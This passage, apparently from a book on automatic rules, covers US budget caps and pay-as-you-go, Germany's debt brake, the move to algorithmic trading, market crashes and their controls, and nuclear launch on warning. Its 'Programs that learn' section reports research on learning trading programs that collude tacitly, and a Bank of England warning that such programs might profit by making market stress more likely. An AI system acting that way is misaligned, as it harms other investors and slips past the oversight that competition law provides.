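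Congress soon overrode cuts that voters noticed, but gave no such relief to programmes whose losses were less visible. In April 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration put air traffic controllers on unpaid leave, and flights ran late across the country. Within a week Congress voted to let the agency use other money to bring the controllers back.

After that, Congress raised the caps in four deals, each covering two fiscal years. The table shows the increases in billions of dollars, as reported in the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019).

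| Fiscal year | Defence | Other spending | Year of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 22 | 22 | 2013 |
| 2015 | 9 | 9 | 2013 |
| 2016 | 25 | 25 | 2015 |
| 2017 | 15 | 15 | 2015 |
| 2018 | 80 | 63 | 2018 |
| 2019 | 85 | 68 | 2018 |
| 2020 | 90 | 78 | 2019 |
| 2021 | 81 | 72 | 2019 |

The early deals raised both caps equally, because some members of each party refused to raise one without the other. To cover part of the cost, Congress repeatedly extended the automatic cuts to Medicare and other benefit programmes. By 2019, these cuts were set to run until 2029 instead of 2021. Congress had therefore undone most of the restraint on its annual spending but kept the smaller, less noticed cuts to benefits.

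### Doctors' fees

Medicare pays doctors a set fee for each service. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula, the Sustainable Growth Rate, that lowered the fees if total spending on doctors rose above a target. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System* (2014) explains that the target was cumulative, so later fees had to make up for past overspending.

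Overriding the formula made the next cut larger, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the target is $100 billion a year and spending on doctors reaches $104 billion. To recover the extra $4 billion, spending must fall to $96 billion the next year, a cut of about 8 per cent. If Congress cancels that cut and spending stays at $104 billion, the excess grows to $8 billion and the following year's cut must be nearly 12 per cent. The real formula spread the recovery over several years, but the excess accumulated in the same way. The formula also gave individual doctors little reason to economise, because everyone's fees fell regardless of what any one doctor did.

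Medicare's formula for paying physicians worked roughly as intended at first, but it later called for cuts of nearly 30 per cent in some years, according to Brookings' *Three cheers for logrolling* (2015). Congress blocked the cuts 17 times between 2003 and 2014, according to the American Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup*. In April 2015, with a cut of 21.2 per cent about to take effect, the Senate voted 92 to 8 to repeal the formula (Backer, 2015, *Medicare legislation repeals flawed physician payment formula, avoids cuts*).

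The formula still had some use in the meantime. Albanese (2023) notes that Congress usually paid for its overrides by reducing other health spending. Budget forecasts counted the scheduled cut to doctors' fees as a saving, so cancelling it appeared as a cost, which members felt obliged to cover.

### Pay-as-you-go after the 2025 tax law

The pay-as-you-go rule lapsed in 2002, and Congress revived it in 2010. The President's budget office now tracks how much new tax and benefit laws add to the deficit, averaged over five years and over ten. If either average is above zero at the end of a congressional session, the President must order spending cuts large enough to offset it.

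The tax and spending law that President Trump signed in July 2025 would increase deficits by $3.4 trillion over ten years. In an August 2025 letter to members of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office put the resulting automatic cut for 2026 at $415 billion. Medicare could lose at most 4 per cent, or $45 billion. Because Congress had exempted Social Security and most programmes for people on low incomes, only about $120 billion could be cut elsewhere. Cutting all of that as well as the Medicare maximum would have saved $165 billion, about two-fifths of what the rule required.

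The cuts never happened, because Congress set the record to zero in a clause of the November 2025 law that ended a government shutdown. OMB (2026), the President's budget office, announced in January that no cuts were required. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) finds that no president has ever ordered cuts under the 2010 law. Congress has excluded or erased a net $17 trillion from the ten-year record, for both tax cuts and new spending. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO* still calls the rule "one of the smartest tools we have in place" and blames Congress for evading it. But a penalty this large is easy to evade, because members of both parties want to stop it and nobody expects it to take effect.

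### Germany's debt brake

The US Congress can undo an earlier Congress's rule by passing an ordinary law. Germany's debt brake is much harder to repeal because Germany put it in the constitution in 2009, and only a two-thirds majority in both houses of parliament can change the constitution. The debt brake limits the federal government's structural deficit (the deficit adjusted for the state of the economy) to 0.35 per cent of GDP.

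With a GDP of €4,000 billion, the basic limit is €14 billion. If output is 1 per cent (€40 billion) below normal, the government may also borrow roughly a fifth of the shortfall, which raises the limit to €22 billion. If output is 1 per cent above normal, the limit falls to €6 billion. Like the Taylor rule, the formula depends on normal output, which can only be estimated. Under the brake's escape clause, a majority of all members of the Bundestag, the lower house, can suspend the limit in a natural disaster or another emergency outside the state's control, if they also adopt a plan to repay the extra debt.

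Germany's parliament suspended the debt brake from 2020 to 2022 because of the pandemic and then the energy crisis. The government moved €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing authority to a climate fund to spend in later years. Opposition Christian Democrats challenged the transfer in the Federal Constitutional Court, which declared it void in November 2023. The judges found that the government had not adequately explained how the climate spending would help to overcome the pandemic emergency, and ruled that it could not save up emergency borrowing for later years. Parliament then had to suspend the brake for 2023 as well, when the year was almost over. Disputes over how to fill the gap in later budgets helped to break up the governing coalition in November 2024.

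The Christian Democrats defended the brake in their campaign and won the election of February 2025. Weeks later they joined the Social Democrats and the Greens to loosen it. They passed the amendment in the outgoing Bundestag because parties that might have blocked it were about to hold more than a third of the seats in the new one. The amendment exempts defence and related security spending above 1 per cent of GDP, allows the states a small structural deficit, and permits a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate projects over twelve years.

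The brake still limits other federal borrowing, but it no longer keeps the total low. The 2026 budget planned about €98 billion of borrowing in the core budget and more than €80 billion through special funds. The government has appointed a commission to propose a permanent reform, which would again need a two-thirds majority in both houses.

Supporters of the brake point out that German public debt fell from about 80 per cent of GDP in 2010 to about 60 per cent in 2019. Critics reply that low interest rates and steady growth caused much of the fall, and that governments met the limit partly by neglecting railways and bridges. Both may be right. The court's ruling shows that the rule could block spending a government had already planned, which the American pay-as-you-go law has never done.

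### Do fiscal rules change deficits?

Fiscal rules are lasting numerical limits on deficits, debt or spending. Countries with such rules tend to run smaller deficits, but thrifty governments are also more likely to adopt them. Suppose that, with or without a rule, thrifty countries would run deficits of 1 per cent of GDP and other countries 4 per cent. If only the thrifty ones adopt rules, the rules would appear in a simple comparison to reduce deficits by three percentage points, even though they have no effect.

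The economists Friedrich Heinemann, Marc-Daniel Moessinger and Mustafa Yeter reviewed 30 statistical studies, which on the whole linked fiscal rules to tighter budgets. The evidence was weaker in studies that tried to correct for the possibility that thrifty governments may be more likely to adopt rules. Francesca Caselli and Julien Reynaud of the International Monetary Fund addressed this problem by using the spread of rules between neighbouring countries, since a country may copy its neighbours' rules for reasons unrelated to its own thrift. In data for 142 countries from 1985 to 2015, the average benefit of having a rule disappeared after this correction, but well-designed rules still improved budget balances. Their method assumes that neighbours' rules affect a country's deficit only through its own rules, which may not hold if neighbours share the same booms and slumps.

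Italian towns provide a cleaner comparison. The national government restricted the deficits of all municipalities in 1999, then exempted those with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants in 2001. Veronica Grembi, Tommaso Nannicini and Ugo Troiano compared towns just below and just above that threshold, before and after the exemption. They included the earlier years because mayors' pay also changes at 5,000 inhabitants, which could itself affect budgets. The exempted towns ran larger deficits and collected less in taxes, so the restrictions had made a difference. But the national government had imposed them, and the towns could not lift them. Congress imposes its penalties on itself and can cancel them whenever enough members agree.

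## Trading by algorithm

Competition makes it harder for exchanges and trading firms to give up automation than for Congress to cancel its automatic spending cuts. An exchange that keeps human traders may lose customers to one that automates, and a firm that waits for a person to approve each order may lose the trade to a faster firm. Between the 1980s and the 2000s, this competition moved most trading in shares and futures from people to programs. Exchanges began using computers to match buyers with sellers, and trading firms then let programs decide what to buy and sell.

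### London loses the Bund

A future is a standard contract to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (LIFFE) opened in 1982. Its traders used open outcry, standing face to face in a pit and making deals by shouting and hand signals. The future on the Bund, the German government's long-term bond, soon became its most popular contract. In November 1990 a new exchange in Frankfurt, the Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB), began trading an almost identical contract entirely by computer.

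For several years this did LIFFE little harm. Traders prefer a busy market, where a large order moves the price less, which helps the exchange that is already bigger. *How and When Do Markets Tip?* (Cantillon and Yin, 2007) shows that DTB's share of Bund trading stayed at about 30 per cent from 1992 to 1996. At first only firms with an office in Germany could use DTB's screens. In 1996 American regulators let traders in the United States connect, and a European directive opened DTB to firms throughout the European Union. DTB later waived its fees and offered LIFFE's members free computers.

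Hodson (1999), in *The Impact of New Technology on the Markets*, recalls that when LIFFE's board met in July 1997 to settle its strategy, the elected members split 10–10 on whether to put most of the exchange's resources into electronic trading. Hodson, then chief executive, and two outside directors carried the vote for it. But that same month the board publicly called open outcry "the fairest and most efficient" system and said it would remain the main one, according to The Independent's *The end of Liffe as we know it*. LIFFE's share of Bund trading fell from about 70 per cent that summer to 19 per cent the following April. In June 1998, 98 per cent of its members voted for electronic trading. LIFFE had lost the Bund contract by mid-July, and it closed its last pits in November 2000.

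The Independent's *Outlook* (1998) blamed the delay on LIFFE's ownership by its members, many of whom were "locals" who traded with their own money and depended on the pits for a living. But the board also had a reasonable case for keeping the pits. Breedon and Holland (1998), in *Electronic versus open outcry markets*, found that trading costs on the two exchanges were similar, and that LIFFE handled larger trades.

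Cantillon and Yin conclude that DTB won mainly by letting more firms trade directly. Most of its new members had never belonged to LIFFE, and many had sent their orders through brokers. Some people in the industry told them that German banks had been forced to use DTB, which would explain why existing traders switched but not why so many new ones arrived.

### Chicago's pits and the first trading programs

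Members of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, or Merc, also defended their trading pits. *Mechanizing the Merc* (MacKenzie, 2015) describes how they approved an electronic system in October 1987 on condition that it never be used to trade a pit's products while that pit was open. Leo Melamed, who led the campaign for automation, later received death threats.

In 1997 Melamed found a way around the condition. The Merc created the E-Mini, a future on the S&P 500 index of large American companies that was one-fifth the size of the version traded in the pit. The exchange's lawyer agreed that it was a different product, so it could trade electronically all day. But five E-Minis were worth the same as one pit contract, so if the pit price was 950.0 and the E-Mini price was 950.5, a trader could buy one contract in the pit, sell five E-Minis and gain $125.

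The Merc installed terminals overlooking the pit so that traders could exploit these gaps. Its computer filled the earliest order first, so a moment's delay could lose the profit. Some firms reprogrammed computer-game joysticks to send orders faster than a keyboard could. Others wrote programs that read the data behind the terminal's display and sent the equivalent of keystrokes, which removed the person altogether. All the early systems known to MacKenzie were designed on the assumption that a person would enter each order.

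The exchange could have chosen a different matching rule. The rival Chicago Board of Trade had designed a system that showed each trader as an icon and let users choose whom to deal with, but it dropped the project because data networks were then too slow. Melamed preferred to fill anonymous orders on a first-come, first-served basis, because some brokers in the pits steered profitable business to their friends. This fits Porter's argument that distrust leads people to adopt impersonal rules. But this rule also rewarded the fastest traders.

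LIFFE's defeat alarmed Chicago, and in January 1999 the Merc's members voted to let its futures trade electronically at any hour. Traders in the largest pit, for interest-rate futures, held out until 2004. By then LIFFE was fully electronic and preparing a competing contract. The Merc's leaders threatened to close the pit unless at least a quarter of the trading moved to screens, and nearly all of it soon did.

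### Portfolio insurance

Some investors had already handed decisions to a formula while people in the pits were still carrying out the trades. Portfolio insurance was a strategy for pension funds and other large investors that wanted to own shares but limit their losses. Most versions used in 1987 relied on models for pricing options, but a simpler version, called constant-proportion portfolio insurance, works in much the same way:

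Amount in shares = multiplier × (value of fund − floor)

The floor is the value the fund's manager wants to protect. With a fund of 100, a floor of 80 and a multiplier of 3, the fund holds 3 × (100 − 80) = 60 in shares and 40 in cash. If share prices fall by 10 per cent, the shares are worth 54 and the whole fund is worth 94. The formula now gives 3 × (94 − 80) = 42 in shares, so the fund must sell 12.

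| | Value of fund | Shares before trading | Shares allowed | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 60 | 60 | – |
| After a 10% fall | 94 | 54 | 42 | Sell 12 |
| After a second 10% fall | 89.8 | 37.8 | 29.4 | Sell 8.4 |
| After a 10% rise from the start | 106 | 66 | 78 | Buy 12 |

The change in share prices triggers the trade, whatever the reason. The floor holds only if the fund can sell before prices fall too far. If prices dropped by more than a third before the fund could trade, it would be worth less than 80.

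A small fund can assume that its sales will not affect prices, but a large group of funds cannot. Suppose that funds worth $100 billion follow the formula, and that every $12 billion they sell lowers prices by 5 per cent. After an initial fall of 10 per cent, they sell $12 billion of shares. The 5 per cent fall that follows makes them sell another $4.2 billion, which lowers prices by a further 1.75 per cent, and the cycle continues with smaller and smaller sales. In total, prices fall by about 17 per cent. If other investors see the sales coming and sell first, prices fall further still.

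### The crash of October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by 22.6 per cent, its largest one-day fall. President Reagan appointed the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), often called the Brady Commission, to explain the fall. It found that news of an unexpectedly large trade deficit and of a proposal to remove tax benefits for company takeovers had started the decline the previous Wednesday. Falling prices then set off selling by portfolio insurers and by a few mutual funds whose customers wanted their money back. Other investors sold because they expected the insurers to sell more.

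Insurers mostly sold futures, which were quicker and cheaper to trade than hundreds of separate shares. This pushed futures prices in Chicago below share prices in New York. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the shares, which pushed down share prices in New York too. On the Monday, insurers sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares, more than 40 per cent of futures volume excluding market makers' trades. They also sold almost $2 billion of shares directly. One institution sold 13 batches of shares, each worth nearly $100 million. The Commission estimated that the formulas required sales of $20 to $30 billion over the few days of the crash, far more than the insurers managed.

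The Commission also noted that the insurance had encouraged the earlier boom. Pension funds bought more shares because they believed they could get out quickly. Each fund's plan to sell depended on finding buyers, but many funds had the same plan. A former member of the Commission's staff recalls in stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash* that the insurance covered $60 to $90 billion of shares.

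The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 1988), the federal futures regulator, disagreed about how much the formulas explained. It argued that selling by portfolio insurers and arbitrageurs could cause at most a brief and limited adjustment between futures and share prices, and that this adjustment resulted from a change in what investors thought shares were worth. Many explanations circulated, as Grundfest (1988), a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), observed in his bibliography *October 19*.

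Foreign markets also fell steeply, although portfolio insurance was mainly an American practice. The economist Richard Roll compared 23 countries and found that prices had fallen less in America than in most of the others that month. However, the American market usually led the rest, so a fall caused by mechanical selling there could have spread abroad. Supporters of the CFTC's view can also point out that the Dow took two years to regain its August 1987 peak. Prices should have recovered sooner if forced sales had been the main reason for the fall.

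Tuesday's trading is better evidence that the formulas mattered. Shortly after noon the Merc suspended futures trading, which kept most portfolio insurers from selling, and the Dow rose by 125 points in 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed, the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. Companies were also announcing plans to buy back their own shares, so the halt may not have caused the whole rise. But the formulas probably made the fall faster and deeper, while the news and high share prices explain why it began. Many clients gave up portfolio insurance afterwards, which they could do just by ending a contract.

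### The race for speed

Once programs traded with one another, firms competed to be first by ever smaller margins. The E-Mini and an American fund known as SPY both follow the S&P 500, so their prices should move together. When the E-Mini's price jumps, a firm may still be offering SPY shares at the old price for a few thousandths of a second. It tries to cancel the offer while other firms try to buy. Against nine equally fast buyers, it cancels in time only once in ten attempts. It covers its losses by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices, so ordinary investors pay more to trade.

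*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, by Cramton, Budish and Shim, studies these price differences using data from the exchanges. According to the Richmond Fed's summary, the median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The profit from each opportunity stayed constant, so competing on speed determined which firm earned it but did not reduce it. Firms still had to keep spending to stay fast. In 2009 one company began laying a straighter cable between Chicago and New Jersey to shorten transmission time slightly. A person needs roughly 200 milliseconds to react to a screen, so nobody can override such a trade while it happens, whereas leaders warned of a missile attack have at least a few minutes.

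The three economists argue that the market's design causes the race, and propose replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions. For example, an exchange would collect orders for a tenth of a second and then carry them all out at a single price. A firm that is one millisecond faster than its rivals would benefit only if news arrived in the last millisecond before the auction, which would happen about one time in a hundred. If several firms wanted the same underpriced shares, they would bid against each other, and the shares would go to the highest bidder instead of the fastest.

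Few exchanges have adopted the idea for their main trading. Taiwan's stock exchange had long matched orders in auctions a few seconds apart but switched to continuous trading in March 2020. An exchange that moves entirely to auctions risks losing business to rivals that trade continuously.

Ordinary market data show which firm won a race to trade but not which firms arrived too late. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) also identifies the losers, because its data include failed messages. The data cover 2.2 billion messages that firms sent to or received from the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015. Each share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had about one race a minute, and races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses.

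A typical race was worth very little, but Aquilina and colleagues put the total cost at about 0.5 basis points of all trading, or £50 on £1 million of shares. They estimate that ending the races would lower the cost of trading by 17 per cent and that, if other markets resemble London, about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide. Automation also reduced brokers' fees and the gap between buying and selling prices. The races seem to waste part of those savings, but it is hard to argue from these figures that investors were better off when shares were traded in the pits.

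### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At about 2.40 p.m. on 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5 per cent in five minutes. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture dropped from about $40 to one cent, while shares in the auction house Sotheby's jumped from $34 to $99,999.99. By 3 p.m. the market had recovered most of its losses.

In September 2010, the staffs of the SEC and CFTC published their account of the 6 May crash. Investors were already nervous about Europe's debts that day, and there were few buyers. At 2.32 p.m. a large investor, widely reported to be the fund manager Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-Minis worth $4.1 billion to protect its shareholdings against a fall in prices. Its algorithm sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains.

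Heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon fast trading firms were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The algorithm counted these trades as volume, so it could sell faster even as real buyers disappeared. Each minute it tried to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the minute before. If the fast firms' trading raised that number from 20,000 to 100,000, the algorithm would try to sell 9,000 contracts instead of 1,800.

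The fall spread from futures to shares. Many firms' programs reached their risk limits and stopped trading, and staff at other firms switched theirs off. For some shares, the only orders left were "stub quotes", orders at absurd prices that firms post with no expectation of trading. Programs filled incoming orders at those prices, so Accenture shares traded at one cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

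Chilton, a member of the CFTC, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit" for the crash. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange objected to the emphasis on a single order, which made up less than 9 per cent of E-Mini volume while the investor was selling. The investor sold more than half of its contracts after the market had turned upwards. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that the crash followed a breakdown in the usual arbitrage between the E-Mini and SPY, so buyers in one market could not absorb the selling in the other. Andrei Kirilenko and three colleagues, who had data identifying each trading account, concluded that high-frequency trading firms did not start the crash but did worsen it.

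In 2015 American prosecutors offered another explanation. They charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house near London, with placing large E-Mini orders that he meant to cancel, to mislead other traders. Sarao pleaded guilty the next year. But he had switched his program off before the steepest part of the fall, and Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin found no good evidence that he caused the crash. They argued that nervous markets and a badly executed sell order were enough to cause it. The sell order probably did set off the collapse, but only because other programs withdrew or passed the contracts on.

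### Knight Capital

The flash crash involved programs from many firms, most of them working as designed. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in American listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its own software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to Power Peg, a program Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

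Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Power Peg, an old program on the router, had a counter that stopped it once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test Power Peg again. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but not the eighth. The new software used a signal that had once switched on Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, that signal started Power Peg on the eighth server, and the program kept sending orders because its counter had been moved.

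Knight had received only 212 customer orders of this kind. In 45 minutes it traded 397 million shares and lost about $10 million a minute. Before the market opened, its system had sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning an error in Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. Knight's main monitoring screen showed the positions growing but could not stop the orders. Staff then removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

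Knight's staff had the authority to stop the trading, but they had no procedure for responding. A rule the SEC adopted in 2010 required brokers to block mistaken orders and orders exceeding preset financial limits. Knight had put a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the router. In 2013 the firm merged with Getco, one of the trading firms that had started out exploiting price gaps between the Merc's pit and its screens.

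### Circuit breakers and price bands

Regulators and exchanges responded to these failures with automatic controls on automated trading. The Brady Commission had called for circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large fall. Wall Street traders generally considered its proposals too radical, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Proposes Single Agency to Oversee Wall St* (1988), but American exchanges introduced circuit breakers in October 1988. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, and stops again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. A 20 per cent fall closes the market for the day.

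The first of these limits halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A review led by the exchanges concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. But it could not show what would have happened without them, and the index still closed 12 per cent lower on one of those days. People used the pauses to reconsider their orders, but computers matched the trades as before when trading resumed. Later that month the New York Stock Exchange closed its trading floor because of the virus and continued trading electronically.

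A circuit breaker can also increase selling, as investors rush to get out before it closes the market. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. The two limits were so close together that after the first halt, investors had reason to fear that they would soon be unable to sell. The rule closed the market on 4 January and again on 7 January, when trading lasted less than half an hour. Regulators suspended the rule that night. Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing later used a mathematical model to show how the prospect of a halt can lower prices and make them more volatile beforehand.

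Price bands apply to individual shares. For a large American company, trades during most of the day must stay within 5 per cent of the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $40, nobody can trade below $38 or above $42. Under this rule, Accenture could not have traded at one cent. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

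These bands prevent absurd trades, but many simultaneous pauses can cause other problems. On 24 August 2015 the bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Traders could not easily value a fund when some of the shares it owned had stopped trading, so some funds fell much further than the shares they owned.

The Merc's own pause during the flash crash was much shorter. At 2.45 p.m. its system stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds because the next trades would have moved the price too far. The price began to recover soon afterwards. Five seconds is too short for an investment committee to reconsider a decision, but it gave other programs time to send new buy orders.

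Cryptocurrency exchanges lend to traders and automatically close a trader's position when the collateral no longer covers the loan. They have no common circuit breaker. In October 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs on China, the exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions in about a day. As with portfolio insurance, falling prices triggered sales that lowered prices further.

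### Blocking and slowing orders

Unlike a circuit breaker, which acts on a whole market, a pre-trade check can stop a single bad order before it reaches an exchange. A kill switch cancels a firm's outstanding orders and prevents new ones. Since 2018 the European Union has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch and to test their programs. Knight's loss shows why pre-trade checks and kill switches matter, but there is little direct evidence on how many accidents they prevent, because the orders a firm blocks internally rarely become public.

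Such checks partly worked at Citigroup in London in May 2022, when a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares accidentally created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The trader dismissed a warning about the rest without having to read all of it, and the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that began selling in portions. It had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader cancelled the order, and share prices fell briefly in several countries. British regulators fined the bank nearly £62 million. A firm limit on order size would have blocked the entire order without relying on the trader to read a warning.

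Speed bumps are meant to make the race less rewarding. IEX, an American exchange, sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. During that time IEX can update the prices of certain resting orders, which stops fast firms from trading with them at an old price. In 2015 the Canadian exchange Alpha introduced a different kind of speed bump, which delayed most orders by a few milliseconds but exempted some orders from firms that supplied prices. Haoming Chen, Sean Foley, Michael Goldstein and Thomas Ruf found that Alpha's prices became more attractive while trading costs rose on other exchanges. Firms with exempt orders could see trades happening elsewhere and withdraw their offers before the delayed orders arrived.

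### Programs that learn

Knight's engineers could read Power Peg's instructions and work out why it kept trading. Newer systems learn from experience which actions get good results, so nobody writes their rules directly. In 2020 the Canadian bank RBC introduced one that decides how to split and time clients' orders. In 2023 the SEC approved a Nasdaq order type in which a learning system adjusts how long an order must wait before it can trade. Nasdaq had previously set a fixed delay.

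Economists have studied whether such programs could learn to collude without anyone programming them to. Suppose a share trades at $100, but two programs have information showing that it is worth $110, and every 100 shares they buy raise the price they both pay by $4.

| First program buys | Second program buys | Price | First program's profit | Second program's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | $104.00 | $300 | $300 |
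| 90 | 50 | $105.60 | $396 | $220 |
| 90 | 90 | $107.20 | $252 | $252 |

Each program earns more by buying 90, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both hold back. When they compete, the price moves closer to the share's true value, which helps everyone else who relies on the price.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated markets in which programs tried different trades, recorded the profits and gradually favoured the most profitable ones. The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, yet they often learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have by competing.

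This happened in two ways. In calm markets, the programs learned to respond to signs of heavy buying by trading aggressively for a while, which punished any program that stopped holding back. In noisier markets, they held back without the threat of punishment. An aggressive trade sometimes lost money through bad luck, and the programs then avoided such trades for good, so they never learned that these trades were usually profitable. Competition law would be hard to apply to either behaviour, because it generally requires an agreement between firms, and here there is none.

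The simulations do not prove that this kind of collusion happens in real markets. They involve a few programs that train for a very long time under stable conditions, whereas real traders face new competitors and constant change. But such collusion would be hard to detect from outside, because each program would appear only to be trading cautiously. Circuit breakers and price bands would not catch it either, because they respond to sudden price movements, which restrained trading does not cause.

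In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that programs trained to make a profit might learn that they can profit from market stress, and act to make it more likely. It also warned that if many firms relied on similar models, they could take similar positions and sell at the same time, as the portfolio insurers did in 1987.

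## Launching nuclear missiles on warning of attack

Nuclear-armed states have kept a person between the alarm and the launch. Under launch on warning, a leader has to decide before any warhead lands, and a land-based missile takes only about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. American missile crews need the president's order to fire, so a human formally makes the decision. But the president has only minutes to weigh the evidence, almost all of which comes from satellites, radars and computers.

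### Vulnerable silos

In October 1962 the US Air Force began placing Minuteman missiles in underground silos. The Secretary of the Air Force told President Kennedy that, once on normal alert, the first twenty could launch in thirty seconds. But the silos were fixed targets, and by 1970 American officials feared that a large Soviet missile, the SS-9, would soon carry several warheads accurate enough to destroy Minuteman missiles in their silos.

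The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified records, has collected documents in which officials argued over what to do. In 1970, Paul Nitze, an arms-control negotiator, saw three choices for the United States: prepare to strike first, launch its missiles on warning, or give up land-based missiles and rely on submarines, which are much harder to find. The country could also "ride out" an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. Launch on warning needed no new missiles, and the Soviet warheads would hit empty silos. But unlike a bomber, a missile launched on a false alarm cannot be called back.

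### From the sensors to the president

After a series of false alarms, Senators Hart and Goldwater wrote *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a report that described how a warning travelled up the American chain of command.

1. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch. Ground radars track the missile itself some minutes later, which provides a check based on different physics.
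2. Computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence headquarters in Colorado, analyse the data. They send the results to two Pentagon command centres and to Strategic Air Command, which at that time controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.
3. Duty officers at the four command posts confer. If NORAD's commander sees a possible threat, a second conference brings in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
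4. If the threat persists, a "missile attack conference" brings in the president.
5. If the president orders a launch, missile crews decode the order, check that it is genuine and fire.

In 1979 the duty officers held 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 about detections of possible threats to North America. As of October 1980, nobody had convened a missile attack conference for a real warning.

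In October 1977 Jimmy Carter became the first president to take part in an exercise simulating a nuclear attack. The National Security Archive (2024) has pieced together the exercise from declassified records. Military planners had prepared three responses to a surprise attack, and a computer program estimated how many people each would kill. They had also written a thick "Decision Handbook" for the president without learning what a president would want in it. Carter found it too complicated. More than 20 people were on the call, and he asked how he could take advice from people he did not know. The planners simplified the options afterwards, but Carter would still have been choosing from a list that others had drawn up.

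A president in Washington could command the forces until the attack hit or try to escape, "but not both", according to a 1978 finding that Burr (2012) quotes in an introduction to a declassified Pentagon history.

### A budget for thirty minutes

The radars that the United States built in the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning, and the satellites that followed gave 25 to 30, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). In November 1979 officials took just under six minutes to establish that one alarm was false. A 1975 study by RAND, a research organisation that works for the Air Force, estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. The table combines these figures, using 25 minutes for the satellites.

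| Minutes | Radar alone | With satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before the first warhead lands | 15 | 25 |
| Assessing the warning | 6 | 6 |
| Sending the order and getting the missiles away | 7 | 7 |
| Left to reach and brief the president and decide | 2 | 12 |

These figures are uncertain. Analysts at McDonnell Douglas, a defence contractor, allowed four minutes to transmit the order and eleven for the crews to carry it out, which would have used up all the warning time from radar. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s who became the best-known critic of launch on warning, said the crews needed three minutes at most.

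Missiles from submarines near the coast leave even less time. On 3 October 1979 a radar mistook a falling piece of rocket for a submarine missile launched off Oregon. At four in the morning the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom said the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". Submarine missiles in the 1970s were too inaccurate to destroy silos, but they could hit Washington and the command posts.

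### How the option entered the war plan

Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser, told President Eisenhower in 1959 that sensors that detected Soviet launches would allow the United States to fire its missiles "before they are destroyed". A year later, the National Security Council's planning board doubted that any warning system would be reliable enough to justify firing missiles that nobody could call back.

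Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told a senator in 1961 that 15 minutes was enough to assess a warning, consult the president and launch the alert bombers and some missiles. But he apparently did not want to use that ability. A witness later recalled that McNamara was "furious" when General Bernard Schriever argued that warning satellites would make launch on warning possible, and that he said the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to avoid doing so. The story depends on that one person's memory, but McNamara did reject the satellites in 1962, saying that they cost too much and duplicated other systems.

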